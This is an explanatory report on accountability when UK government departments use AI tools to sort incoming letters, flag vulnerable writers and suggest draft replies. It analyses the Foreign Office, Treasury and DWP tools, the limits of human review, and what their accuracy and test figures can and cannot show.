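# Accountability when AI sorts and drafts government replies to citizens and legislators

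## How governments answer letters, and what accountability requires of a reply

Government correspondence is the letters and emails that a government department exchanges with the people who write to it, mainly members of the public and legislators. Officials read each message, decide which team should handle it and draft a reply, which an official or a minister then sends. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming messages, match them to wording the department has approved, and write drafts for officials to check.

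The change affects accountability because a letter is one of the few ways a person outside government can make a department explain itself. If nobody understands what the letter is about, or the reply addresses something else, the person gets no explanation. Written rules cover most steps of the process in the United Kingdom, so it is a convenient example of how departments handled letters before AI.

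### One letter, before AI

Suppose a parent worried about what their child sees on social media writes to their Member of Parliament (MP), and the MP forwards the letter to a minister at the Department for Education. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Handling Correspondence* (2021), which applies across central government, sets out what should happen next.

Staff in a correspondence unit open the letter and log it in a case database. In 2018 the unit at the Department for Transport told colleagues that copying names and addresses from scanned post took time and easily introduced mistakes, according to PublicTechnology's *Department for Transport develops AI tool for handling correspondence*. Finding the right official was even harder, because people change jobs and some letters raise unusual topics or need an answer from more than one team.

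Online safety belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the unit asks that department to take the case. The unit has one working day to ask, and the other department has three to respond (five if the letter came straight from a member of the public). The first department remains responsible until the second accepts. Somebody must also tell the MP where the letter has gone.

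The letter then reaches a policy team, where an official drafts the reply from standard lines, which are policy wording already cleared for public use. Robin Watts, a former civil servant who drafted about 100 such replies in four years, explained in Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens* (2026) that each team keeps these lines as a script of bullet points, and the drafter picks the most relevant. If the parent's letter is one of hundreds with the same text, the department may treat it as part of a campaign and send everyone a standard reply, a complete answer written in advance.

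A minister signs, the unit emails the MP's office, and the case closes. This should take no more than 20 working days, counted from the day after the letter arrived. A holding reply, which apologises for the delay and gives a date for the full answer, does not meet that target. Only a "substantive reply" does, which the Cabinet Office defines as one that answers "all or most of the points or questions raised". A reply can therefore leave one of the parent's questions unanswered and still count. The Cabinet Office updated the guide in September 2024, and its public web page, the *Government Correspondence Hub*, still lists the aims of replying within 20 days and giving a substantive response.

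### Three kinds of message

The parent had other ways to reach government, and the choice of route affects who answers and who gets to see the answer.

If the parent had written directly to the department, an official would have replied. Civil servants call this "treat official" mail, and it includes enquiries, opinions and requests for help. Complaints about how a department has treated someone and freedom of information (FOI) requests each follow a separate procedure. The separation matters because a reply to a complaint has to contain more. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman independently investigates complaints about public bodies. Its guidance, *Writing and communicating your final response*, advises the body to state whether something went wrong, show that it understands the effect on the person, and explain how it will put things right. An answer to a policy enquiry does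 not need to state whether something went wrong. People who have suffered from a mistake may not know whether they are writing a complaint or an enquiry, and if the sorter files their complaint as an enquiry, they do not get that finding.

Ministers sign the replies to most letters that legislators send on behalf of constituents. The main exception is letters about an agency's day-to-day business, which the agency's chief executive may answer. Other staff may handle the letter first. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a complaints team receives an MP's complaint, aims to resolve it within 15 working days and then writes to the MP, the minister Andrew Western told the Commons on 25 February (*Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). For passports, a central Home Office team receives the MP's complaint and, if it cannot answer, emails a specialist team at HM Passport Office for the facts.

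A written parliamentary question is a formal question from a legislator that a minister must answer in writing on the public record. Parliament's database entry for a Cabinet Office answer of January 2025 includes the question, the answer, the date and the minister, with separate fields to mark a holding answer and a correction. There is no comparable public record of letters. If a department sends a wrong letter to one constituent and a right one to another, no one outside the department can compare the two unless the recipients happen to do so.

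### What a letter contributes to accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what it did and give reasons for it. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is bad. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, in which "accountable" is a compliment close to "responsible" or "open".

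Here the actor is the department, headed by a minister. The parent is a weak forum, able to ask and to judge but not to impose a penalty. The MP is a stronger one, because an MP who dislikes the answer can ask again in public and sits in the House to which ministers answer. More distant forums include the ombudsman, the courts and public inquiries. A single letter seldom amounts to the whole relationship that Bovens describes, but it supplies parts of it. The department learns from it that someone has questioned its conduct, and it needs to know that before it can justify itself. Under the correspondence rules, the letter also obliges the department to explain. It leaves a record that a stronger forum can use later.

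The definition does not require the department to agree with the person who wrote to it. A reply can refuse everything the parent asked for and still be a proper account, as long as it explains the conduct the parent asked about and somebody in the department can answer for it afterwards. A reply about a different matter fails that test, even if it is courteous and accurate.

The Post Office scandal shows how government replies can go wrong without AI. Faults in Horizon, the computer system British post offices used for their accounts, made money appear to be missing. The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches, for losses that were not real. On 20 May 2010 Alan Bates, who led a group of subpostmasters, wrote to the postal affairs minister, Edward Davey, to ask for a meeting about Horizon. Davey (2010) opened his reply by citing the government's "arm's length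 relationship" with the company, which had been free to run its own business since 2001, and he declined to meet. In October he again explained the 2001 reforms and the arm's length role, this time to an MP who had a constituent named Peter Holmes, the subject of the letter (*Letter from Edward Davey MP to Mary Glindon MP*, 2010). The wording of the two letters is close enough to suggest that both were drafted from the same set of standard lines.

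Bates wrote back, and officials then advised a meeting for "presentational reasons", because of possible publicity, The Independent reported. In his statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), Davey apologised for taking five months to meet Bates and for not seeing through what he called the Post Office's lies. Zoe Conway's BBC report *Why weren't concerns over the plight of sub-postmasters listened to?* says that Davey and another former minister, Pat McFadden, also spoke of an immense workload and of having to rely on their officials.

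Bates's letter informed the minister, Davey, who explained himself in his reply, but he began with who ran the Post Office, although Bates had written about its computer system. A fuller reply might not have exposed the system's faults either, because by Davey's account the Post Office was misleading the people who would have drafted it. The record proved more useful than the replies, because both letters were evidence before a public inquiry fourteen years later.

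### Generic replies and the deadline

Watts thinks that many replies, perhaps most, fall well short of the government's own standard, so it would be unfair to measure AI-drafted replies against an ideal letter from an official who has thought hard about the writer's problem. The scripts officials use explain and defend existing policy. They contain no doubts and no frank statement of trade-offs, so a letter about a person's particular hardship gets what he calls a "generic broadcast" of policy. Junior officials feel safe with a script because a sentence from outside it might be wrong or end up in the press. In a shorter article, *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*, Watts (2026) adds that many of them eventually stop fighting the template and just use it.

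He blames the government's annual figures, which measure only how fast departments reply and so lead them to focus on speed. He proposes measuring the quality of replies, training officials to write with more empathy, and trying other forums, such as workshops for people who have written in. He also warns that AI drafting will make matters worse if departments adopt it while speed is still the goal.

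This account comes from one former official, who now works for a consultancy that advises public bodies on change. Documents support what he says about speed, however. The former UK Border Agency had a target of answering 95% of MPs' letters within 20 working days and divided this into shorter deadlines for each section. The Home Office's *Handling MPs' and 'treat as official' correspondence for CC cases* (2013), a guide for staff on criminal cases, gave them 12 days to produce a draft and mentioned "league tables" for senior directors.

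In September 2025 an MP asked whether the Cabinet Office minister had recently assessed how efficiently government answers the public. Nick Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Government Departments*, replied that the Cabinet Office works with departments "to monitor the quality and timeliness of correspondence". The annual figures, however, contain nothing on quality. The reply is also a small example of the problem, because it described an activity when the MP had asked about an assessment.

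Watts saw people write again, some of them repeatedly and with growing anger, to point out that nobody had answered their question. They risk getting no further reply, because a department may decline to answer "vexatious" letters, which the *Government Correspondence Hub* defines as the same enquiry made multiple times after an initial response. The 2021 guide included the condition that the department should first have responded fully. The public wording leaves that condition out, so it could cover a person who keeps asking because the first reply missed the point.

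### Why departments want help

Departments and agencies received 181,927 letters from MPs and peers in 2025, 31% more than in 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026). They answered 71% within 20 working days. The visa and border services raise the overall rate, since they handle about a third of the letters and answered 89% of theirs on time. Without them, the rate works out at about 62%. The Department for Work and Pensions answered 36% on time.

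Many public servants attribute their growing workload to chatbots. Councils and other UK bodies are receiving more and longer complaints, with no extra budget to deal with them, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (9 November 2026). Some of the complaints rely on irrelevant or invented references, which staff have to check. Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales noticed more complaints about its social services that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). The workload has grown in MPs' offices too. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026), which draws on the author's 18 months in one of these offices, cites staff estimates that email has doubled in a year. Written parliamentary questions also doubled in 2025, according to The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026).

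Many official procedures are hard to use, sometimes on purpose, and the difficulty has kept demand down. Sam Freedman (2026) argued in *Drowning in slop* that AI removes this limit. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) conducted the widest survey of the effect in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They searched 12 countries for surges in requests that officials or reputable outsiders attributed to AI, and kept 84 cases out of 2,288 candidate services. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply. Requests were longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

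A department counts a four-page letter with a dozen points as one case and has the same 20 days to answer it as a two-line query, even though a substantive reply must address most of those points. Long letters may partly explain delays at the Department for Work and Pensions. In an answer of 23 February, Western (2026), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, blamed the delays on more enquiries from MPs and on cases that needed more investigation. The Cabinet Office's count for that department barely rose during 2025, from 2,223 letters in the first quarter to 2,364 in the last, although the count may not cover every enquiry he meant.

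AI's share of the rise is much less certain than the headlines suggest. Government received 70,833 letters from MPs and peers in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, according to the Cabinet Office's *Responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers Q3 2022*. No quarter of 2025 came near that number. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and they have figures over time for only 25 of their cases. Ben Worthy of Birkbeck College, who surveyed local government FOI officers in 2025 and 2026, found that relatively few requests involve AI, though those few add to the strain. The rise also has older causes. In a survey of 627 MPs' staff, reported in PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs* (2026), 64% had difficulty meeting the demands of the job in the time expected. Estelle Warhurst, of the group behind the survey, pointed to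 cuts at citizens' advice bureaus and legal advice centres, which lead people to turn to their MP instead.

Governments brought in AI tools explicitly in response to the load in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 14 they made it harder to apply, for example by blocking submissions. The case for AI is easiest to make for campaign emails, which take seconds to send but hours to answer, and Claudia Davey would let MPs use it for these. Casework, meaning one person's problem with a benefit or a visa, usually makes up less of an MP's inbox than policy and campaign mail but takes more work, as PoliticsHome has explained, and it is not always clear at first how much. The civic technology charity mySociety also separates casework from campaigning in its *New report* (2025) on messages sent through its website WriteToThem. An AI system that handles both must first tell them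 apart.

### The tools in plain words

Triage means sorting incoming messages by type, topic, urgency or destination before anyone deals with their substance. Departments tried to automate it well before chatbots. In 2018 the Department for Transport, which received about 70,000 pieces of correspondence a year, built a prototype using a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Trained on 5,000 parliamentary questions, the network picked the right team 90% of the time. Zach Arundel, who worked on it, thought that was "probably not good enough for an actual product". At that rate, 7,000 of the 70,000 items would go to the wrong team first each year. Sorting by individual official looked even harder, because most officials answered fewer than ten items a year, which would have given the network little to learn from.

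Newer tools can use a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can classify, summarise and write it. Such a model does not need thousands of examples from each team, but it can write a fluent paragraph that is false, and a busy official may not spot the error.

Retrieval-augmented generation is one way to reduce that risk. Software searches a chosen set of documents for passages that seem relevant to the letter, then gives them to the language model along with the letter, and the model drafts a reply from them. Even if every sentence in the draft has a source, the search may have fetched passages on the wrong subject, or the documents may not contain the answer. If the documents consist of standard lines, the tool will tend to speed up production of the generic replies that Watts complains of.

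Departments usually promise a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. The housing ministry, MHCLG, tells correspondents in its privacy notice that AI assists with parts of its process and that staff review all suggestions before acting on them.

Outsiders can learn more from algorithmic transparency records, public forms in which a UK public body describes an algorithmic tool, its checks and its risks. The government made them mandatory for central departments in 2024, and 59 were public by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). A department must publish one for any tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or deals directly with the public. The Foreign Office has published a record for the tool that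 sorts its letters, FCDO: Correspondence Triage, although a program that only suggests a team or a draft to an official may not seem to meet either condition. Each department writes its own records, so they are better evidence of what it intends a tool to do than of how well the tool does it.

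## Who reads a letter after automated triage

In August 2024, The Telegraph reported that letters and emails to the Treasury were "already being read by an AI tool" (quoted in Slashdot's *UK Treasury Sparks Row Over Use of AI To Handle Taxpayer Complaints*). A government spokesperson responded that Treasury staff would continue to write all public correspondence. Both statements could be true, because "read" can mean at least five things, and a triage tool does only some of them.

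### Five meanings of "read"

| Meaning | What has happened to the letter | Effect of a triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | The department's system holds it | Software also logs it, which staff used to do by hand |
| Classifying | It has a type, a topic and a destination | Software replaces staff, who can correct the result |
| Summarising | A shorter version exists | Software replaces staff, or adds a step that staff used to skip |
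| Reading in full | A person has gone through all of it | A person still does this, but after software has classified and summarised the letter |
| Considering | Someone with power to act has weighed what it says | A person still does this, and may know only what the earlier steps pass on |

With a triage tool, full reading comes later in the order of work, though it may happen sooner after the letter arrives. When staff sorted letters by hand, somebody had to look at each one to find out what it was about, and that person might notice something odd. Software removes this first look, so the first person to open the letter already has a description of it.

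Someone with the power to act on a letter may also see only a summary of it. A Canadian trade official told parliamentarians that staff answer emails that contain questions and include those that contain only opinions in a "weekly roll-up" for the minister (transcript on openparliament.ca). The minister may well take those opinions seriously without reading the emails themselves.

Even when people did all the sorting, not every letter got a careful reading. An official testified that Canada's prime minister received about 1.7 million letters and emails in one year and that 35 people reviewed them, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. If they shared the work equally, each person had about 220 items every working day, or roughly two minutes per item. A fair test of an AI tool would compare it with a person working at that pace.

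### The Foreign Office tool, step by step

The most detailed public account of a triage tool is *Correspondence Triage*, a transparency record that the UK Foreign Office (FCDO) published on 16 December 2025. Since the tool went live in March 2024, the department's correspondence mailbox has received an average of 30,540 emails a month, or about 366,000 a year. That is twice the number of letters that MPs and peers sent to the whole of government in 2025, so most of it must come from other people.

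CEOX Services, a private company, built the tool on Microsoft software after making a similar one for another department. Seven of the tool's 14 models do narrow jobs such as finding a name or recognising a language. The other seven are prompts, or written instructions, for OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 or its smaller version.

Suppose a woman whose brother is in prison abroad emails the Foreign Secretary and asks the minister to raise his case with that country's government. Her email goes through ordinary spam filters and then the tool before anyone on the correspondence team deals with it.

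The Foreign Office runs a check called "No Response Required" early, to save processing time and AI credits. It returns true or false, with a reason and a citation. An email can be marked as needing no response because it contains offensive language or asks no policy question. That wording matters for the woman's email. An official would see at once that she needs an answer, but she is asking for help for one man, and it is debatable whether that is a policy question.

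Other models extract her name and contact details, any reference number, the countries and cities she mentions, and the minister she is writing to. Software then assigns the email a theme, such as the UK's relationship with the European Union, and a sub-theme. It also attaches up to three key terms from a stored list, chosen by how often they occur in the email. Another prompt labels the "nature of correspondence", which covers what the writer is asking for, the overall sentiment, or both.

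The email can then take one of three routes. If it belongs to another department, as many visa enquiries do, the tool labels it for forwarding. If it repeats a common enquiry or comes from a petition that has always received the same answer, the tool selects a standard reply. Otherwise, software enters the details in eCase, the department's case database, and matches the case to a team that will draft an answer. The woman's email should take the third route. In the Foreign Office's tests, the model that selects the route was correct about 60% of the time.

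### What "All emails are reviewed" covers

The team member who receives the case checks the tool's predictions and can overwrite the case type or any other field. A project team monitors the tool's performance. Employees still prepare, sign off and send replies, and the tool does not write them. FCDO also promises that people will check all the information before a response goes to a member of the public.

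The Foreign Office makes its broadest promise in the form's section on appeals, where it entered "N/A" and explained that "all emails are reviewed once they have been triaged by the correspondence tool." In effect, the department offers this review in place of an appeal against the sorting. The woman never sees the label, so she can challenge only the reply she gets.

"Reviewed" could mean that a person reads the whole email, or only glances at a category and a summary to see whether they look plausible. The workload makes the second interpretation tempting. The mailbox receives about 1,450 emails each working day. At two minutes each, as in the Canadian example, reviewing them would take six to seven people working full-time. At 20 seconds each, one person could nearly manage it. The Foreign Office has not published the team's size or how long a review takes.

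Reviewers also start from the tool's version of the letter. Suppose the tool files the woman's email under passports because she mentions her brother's expired passport several times. The reviewer can change the category but first has to suspect that it is wrong, and people who check a machine's suggestions tend to accept them (automation bias). Being able to change the tool's entries helps even less when the category is right but the summary leaves out something important, because no field on the screen contains an error.

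Emails marked as needing no response are the hardest to reconcile with the promise. Two of the safeguards, the check before sending and the employee's signature, apply only to replies. The person who receives a case checks its predictions, but the department does not explain who receives a case it does not intend to answer. "All emails are reviewed" ought to include these, and the tool's stated reason and citation would help the reviewer. But the citation can only point to a passage that supports the label, so the reviewer has to read the rest of the email to find a question the tool missed.

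When the government published an earlier batch of transparency records in December 2024, it said in *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* that trained staff "remain behind the ultimate decision-making process". Decisions about correspondence include what to say in a reply, whether to reply at all, and whether to send the letter to another department, which may take days to discover that the letter is not theirs.

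### The content filter

The Foreign Office uses GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, which screens the model's input and output. If Microsoft's filter flags either as offensive or too sensitive, the model returns nothing useful. The Foreign Office then classes the email as offensive, and staff can review it.

Suppose the woman writes that the guards beat her brother, gave him electric shocks and raped him, and she quotes their insults. A filter that looks for violent or sexual language may stop her email even though she is reporting the violence. This depends on her wording and the filter's settings, and FCDO gives no figure for how often it happens.

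If the filter stops her email, the "No Response Required" prompt produces no usable answer. The prompts for theme and nature would probably fail too, since they use the same text. The email gets the label "offensive", which is also one of the two grounds for sending no response. A letter about torture could therefore be sorted into the same category as a letter full of abuse for the minister.

The effect on the woman depends on when staff open that pile. If they open it before the routine mail, the filter helps her, because someone has to read her actual words early, with no summary to rely on. But a busy team has an obvious reason to leave a pile labelled "offensive" until last. The Foreign Office says that a user "can" review these emails, but it sets no deadline.

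The label also affects the department's counts of its mail. Suppose 50 families email in one month about torture in the same country, and the filter stops half of the emails. The count for that country or for human rights would show 25 emails, and the other 25 would appear as a rise in offensive mail. A separate label, such as "filter could not process", would avoid this, and staff could open those emails the same day.

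Software can treat a mention of abuse or self-harm as a reason to give a letter attention. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes one tool that the benefits department built to pick out such letters.

### The Treasury's tool and the 30% claim

The Treasury also has a triage tool, whose transparency record was part of the December 2024 batch. According to extracts in The Independent's *Treasury using AI to reply to taxpayers' emails* (2025), the tool runs automatically when an email arrives, summarises the message and flags it under headings such as "high risk" or "meeting request". If it detects a routine question, it may suggest standard lines, but a Treasury employee still prepares and signs off the response.

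Sir Julian Lewis (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, read another extract to the Commons when he asked whether ministers would still hear of MPs' concerns. It described "the automatic matching of correspondence with appropriate standard responses". The equivalent phrase in the Foreign Office's record refers to matching letters "with the correct drafting teams". An official who gets a letter from the right team's queue still has to work out what to answer, whereas one who gets it with a suggested answer attached may read it mainly to check that the answer will do. The Foreign Office tool also suggests answers, but only for repeat enquiries.

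Treasury officials reported an accuracy of about 70% in tests and called this "as good or better than existing processes". The comparison is fair if they measured human sorters in the same way. They accepted that emails might go to the wrong person but expected staff to correct this quickly. That is plausible when the recipient can see that a letter is not for them, but less so when a letter reaches the right team with the wrong standard lines.

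In August 2024 the government spokesperson said that the tool had been in use for four months and had "increased productivity by 30 per cent". If ten people used to handle 1,000 letters a week, a 30% gain would let them handle 1,300, or let about eight people handle the original 1,000. The spokesperson mentioned a saving on contractors during busy periods but did not explain what the Treasury had counted to get the 30% figure.

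The Treasury probably did not measure the time spent per letter. In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked for the average cost of a case in 2024–25, the financial year in which the tool came into use. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied that the department could not give a figure because it did not attribute precise staff time to each case (Parallel Parliament, *Treasury*, 2025). The 30% may still describe something real, such as the number of cases closed each week. But it does not show how many letters a person read in full, and a team could reach it by reading less.

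The two departments also claim, in the same words, to save "several hours of manual work per day for multiple team members". The Foreign Office published this a year after the Treasury, so the phrase looks more like borrowed text than a measurement by either department.

### Do urgent letters get read sooner?

The best argument for triage is that it helps the people who most need a quick answer. That argument depends on four claims, and the evidence for them varies.

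The argument for triage starts from the fact that urgent letters wait in the same queue as routine ones. Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage* reports that British nationals abroad send the Foreign Office about 100,000 written consular enquiries a year, on matters such as lost passports and marriages overseas, and that replies used to take several days. MPs have the same difficulty with their growing inboxes, and Parliament's digital service is working with them on technology to filter and prioritise messages, according to a House of Commons session published by Westminster Brief. A constituent's letter may in future be sorted automatically twice, first at the MP's office and then at the department.

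The argument also requires software to recognise urgency from the text. A language model can do this for many letters, such as one from a person who writes that they are stranded without medicine. FCDO lists timely identification of high-priority and high-risk mail among the tool's benefits. But it doesn't give detecting urgency as the task of any of the 14 models it describes, so staff presumably infer urgency from the theme, the nature of the request or the sentiment. Sentiment is a poor guide because some people in serious trouble write calmly, while some campaign emails are furious.

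Even an imperfect triage tool can shorten the average wait for urgent letters. In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 letters, five of them urgent, and can read 20 a day. If staff take the letters in random order, they read an urgent letter on day three on average. If the tool instead flags four of the urgent letters and files the fifth as routine, staff read the four on the first day and leave routine mail until last, reaching the fifth on day five. The average falls from 3 days to 1.8, but the person who wrote the fifth letter waits two days longer than the random-order average. If the tool had marked that letter as needing no response, that person might wait indefinitely.

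Staff must then open the flagged letters first. That depends on management, and the Foreign Office does not describe the order in which its team works. The most impressive speed figure comes from a separate Foreign Office tool, which matches consular enquiries to answers that officials have written in advance. Cavanaugh reports in *UK bets big on AI-driven diplomatic services* that response times fell from 10 days to a few seconds. Enquiries that a prepared answer can settle are mostly routine, so people in a crisis benefit only indirectly, if staff use the time saved to help them.

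That is the weakest part of the case, because a department can also use the saving to cut spending. Fran Heathcote, who leads the civil service union PCS, did not object to AI in principle, but she warned that departments cut staff in the expectation that it will work well, leaving "too few humans left behind to pick up the broken pieces", The Independent reported. The Treasury's plans partly confirmed her fear ten months later. In *Departmental Efficiency Plans*, a policy paper of June 2025, the government wrote that further AI would allocate the Treasury's cases and draft responses from standard lines, allowing "central resources to be scaled back". The Treasury expects AI and automation across all its work to save £6 million a year by 2028–29. Fewer central staff could still read urgent letters promptly, but the gain would then have to come from the flags alone.

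### What summaries and counts leave out

Automated triage may hide a new kind of problem even if it gets every known kind of urgent letter to the right person. Departments often learn about such problems from a detail that the writer mentions in passing.

Suppose that 20 people write to the Foreign Office in one month about trouble at the same foreign airport. Most want help with a missed flight or a confiscated passport, but each also mentions once that border officers copied the phones of travellers with dual nationality. A typical email contains the word "passport" six times, "embassy" four times and "phone" once. The tool picks key terms by frequency, so it would attach "passport" and "embassy". A summary focused on the writer's request would mention the passport and the flight. At the end of the month, a manager would see an accurate count of 20 more letters about passports but would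 not learn from it that border officers had started copying phones.

The tool assigns each email to an existing theme or to "No Theme", and takes its key terms from a list drawn up by staff. If nobody has thought of a problem, it has no entry, and letters about it will be spread across the nearest themes. The tool also keeps its data for only 60 days, which is long enough to spot a campaign but not a complaint that arrives twice a month for a year. Many emails also go into eCase, which keeps records longer, but staff would search it by the same categories.

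Counting by theme works better for public consultations than for letters, because in a consultation the department has chosen the questions and wants to know how many people gave each kind of answer. The government's tool for this, Consult, scored 0.76 out of 1 on an accuracy measure in its first public test, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*. Letter writers choose their own subjects, sometimes ones the department did not know to ask about.

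This loss of detail comes largely from what departments ask the software to produce. Under the old system, the 20 letters might have gone to ten different officials, none of whom saw more than two. Software processes all of them, and a language model with the right instructions could flag any fact that doesn't fit the chosen theme and compare it with other letters. The published description of the Foreign Office tool includes no output for unusual facts. Counts are still very good for detecting a sudden rise in a known problem, and the Foreign Office chose its design partly to cope with extreme surges of email in a crisis.

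Better summaries would also help reviewers. One tool listed in the government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* records summarises referrals about people who may need to be barred from certain work, and links its headlines to the source material. Caseworkers can go straight from a statement in the summary to the passage behind it, which makes invented or distorted statements easy to catch. Omissions are harder to catch because the summary has no link to the missing material.

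Departments could also have someone read a random sample of emails in full. One per cent of the Foreign Office's mail is about 305 emails a month, or ten hours' work at two minutes each. This would help estimate how often the categories are wrong, but it would probably miss the airport problem, since the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of the 20 letters. The officials who answer the letters are much more likely to discover the problem if they open the originals and can report what they find. At the Foreign Office, ordinary caseworkers can view the list of themes, but only "super users" can add a new one.

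## Which letters are missed, and why nobody notices

The Foreign Office's "No Response Required" check can pass on an email that needs no answer, which takes a minute of an official's time. It can also mark an email as needing no answer when the writer has asked for help. Officials notice the first mistake because they see the email. The second is much harder to notice, and the writer cannot tell it apart from a slow reply.

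Suppose 1,000 letters arrive and ten are urgent. The base rate, the share of all letters that are urgent, is 1%. A tool that looks for urgent letters flags 40, including eight of the urgent ones. The other 32 flagged letters are false positives, or false alarms. The two urgent letters the tool didn't flag are false negatives, or misses. The tool's recall, the share of urgent letters it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged letters that are urgent, is 20%.

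Departments often publish a different number, accuracy, the share of all letters that the tool sorts correctly. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. It can also be very high when the tool is useless. If ten letters in 1,000 are urgent, a tool that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

### The Foreign Office's accuracy figures

The Foreign Office model that chooses an email's route is right about 60% of the time. It replaced a model that the Foreign Office found to be right about 34% of the time. The same transparency record gives 73% for an earlier model that did the same job. It seems likely that this was the model later found to be 34% accurate. If so, its accuracy more than halved between one test and the next.

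FCDO does not explain the drop, but the training data may be the cause. Staff had 454 examples for this task, and they shortened the emails to the part that indicated the category. Real emails also contain background, pleasantries and perhaps a second subject, so a model could do well on the extracts and badly on full emails. A department that ran only the first test would have believed the better figure.

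The "No Response Required" check scored 90% in acceptance testing, where users try out software before it goes live. Suppose the mailbox receives its average of 30,540 emails in a month, 20% of them need no reply, and the check is right 90% of the time both for those emails and for the rest. It would correctly mark about 5,497 of the 6,108 emails that need no reply, but it would also wrongly mark about 2,443 of the 24,432 that do need one. Of the roughly 7,940 emails marked as needing no response, 31% would need one and might not get it.

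The share is so much higher than 10% because most emails need a reply, so wrongly marking a tenth of them produces many mistakes. If only 5% of emails needed no reply, about 68% of those marked would be mistakes, compared with 10% if half needed none. FCDO has not published what proportion of emails need no reply, so nobody outside the department can tell which of these figures is closest.

FCDO has also not published how the errors divide. In the 20% example, 90% accuracy means 3,054 wrong decisions a month. From that figure alone, the number of writers who lose a reply could be anywhere from none, if every error is an unnecessary referral to staff, to 3,054 a month, or about 100 a day, if every error is a wrongly marked email. A careful department would tune the check to pass doubtful emails to staff, and FCDO may have done so. Staff may also catch many of the mistakes when they review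 the emails.

### How the Whitemail scanner works

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses AI to find the letters that most need attention. "Whitemail" is its name for post that has no automatic handling rules, which is roughly everything except its own forms. Lianne Anderton, who led delivery at the department's automation unit, put the volume of whitemail at 8 million items in a slide presentation, and said the department scans it because of a "greater risk of failing to help our most vulnerable claimants in time".

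Suppose a man writes by hand that he has lost his flat, is sleeping at his sister's and has not eaten since Tuesday. His letter is one of about 25,000 documents the software processes each day. The software converts the scanned handwriting to text and removes personal data. A language model called BART then compares the text with eight kinds of vulnerability, including financial hardship, domestic abuse and suicide.

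BART, which Facebook's researchers published in 2019, is tiny by current standards. The version that DWP uses was trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To use it for sorting, developers turn each theme into a sentence, such as "This person is in financial hardship". The model estimates the probability that a letter implies that sentence, and the scanner flags the letter if the estimate is above a set threshold. This method, called zero-shot classification, doesn't need thousands of labelled letters, and it can detect hardship in a letter that never uses the word.

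If the scanner flags the man's letter, its reference number and theme go on a daily list. An analytics team checks the list and passes cases to the benefit teams or to specialist support, where someone can open the original scan and decide what to do.

If the scanner doesn't flag the letter, a second tool gives it one of nine everyday labels. The man has moved, so his letter could be labelled "change of address". That label would be correct, and an official who saw it would have no reason to suspect anything more serious.

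Removing personal data protects the man's privacy but may also remove clues. DWP says it redacts "protected characteristics", a term in equality law that includes disability and pregnancy. A letter from a pregnant woman with no money for food would then reach the model without any mention of her pregnancy. The software presumably leaves in some signs of disability, since mental health is one of the scanner's themes, but DWP does not explain which signs it removes and which it keeps.

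### What 15 successes out of 15 can prove

Before the scanner went live, DWP tested it on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. DWP reports that the model handled the test set "without failure".

That sounds better than it is. If a scanner misses 5% of the letters on some theme, it still has a 46% chance of getting 15 out of 15, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 15 times is 0.46. If it misses 10%, the chance is 21%. The chance falls to 5% only when the miss rate reaches about 18%. So a perfect score on 15 documents is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a scanner that misses up to 18% of real cases. (This is a one-sided bound. The stricter two-sided version gives about 22%.)

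Medical researchers face this problem when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the shortcut they use, called the "rule of three". If none of *n* patients has the side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. The rule needs more than 30 cases, so it does not suit a test of 15, but it shows that DWP's scanner would have to get about 300 documents right in a row to rule out a miss rate above 1% on one theme.

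DWP could fairly reply that it tested eight themes. With no failures in 120 documents, the upper bound on the overall miss rate falls to about 2.5%. But an average across themes offers little reassurance if the weak theme is suicide, and each theme was still tested on only 15 documents.

Both bounds also assume that the test documents resemble real letters and that the developers had not already used them to adjust the scanner. DWP used the same documents to test the model and to set its thresholds and label synonyms, which partly ensured a good score. People who write a dummy letter about financial hardship also know what it is supposed to show, while real writers often leave the important point until the third paragraph or only hint at it.

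### Why checking the list cannot reveal the misses

After launch, DWP staff reviewed the scanner's output every day, which is a much bigger test than 15 documents. To see what staff could learn from this review, suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a day's 25,000 letters are urgent, and that the scanner flags 80% of the urgent letters and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
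|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Not urgent | 495 | 24,255 | 24,750 |
| Total | 695 | 24,305 | 25,000 |

The staff who work through the list of 695 letters find that 200 of them, or 29%, are urgent. They can complain about the 495 false alarms, but the 50 urgent letters that were missed are not on the list.

Now suppose the scanner had missed 800 urgent letters instead of 50. Its recall would be only 20%, but its list of flagged letters could contain exactly the same 695 letters. Staff who check only the flagged letters can measure precision but not recall, however carefully they check.

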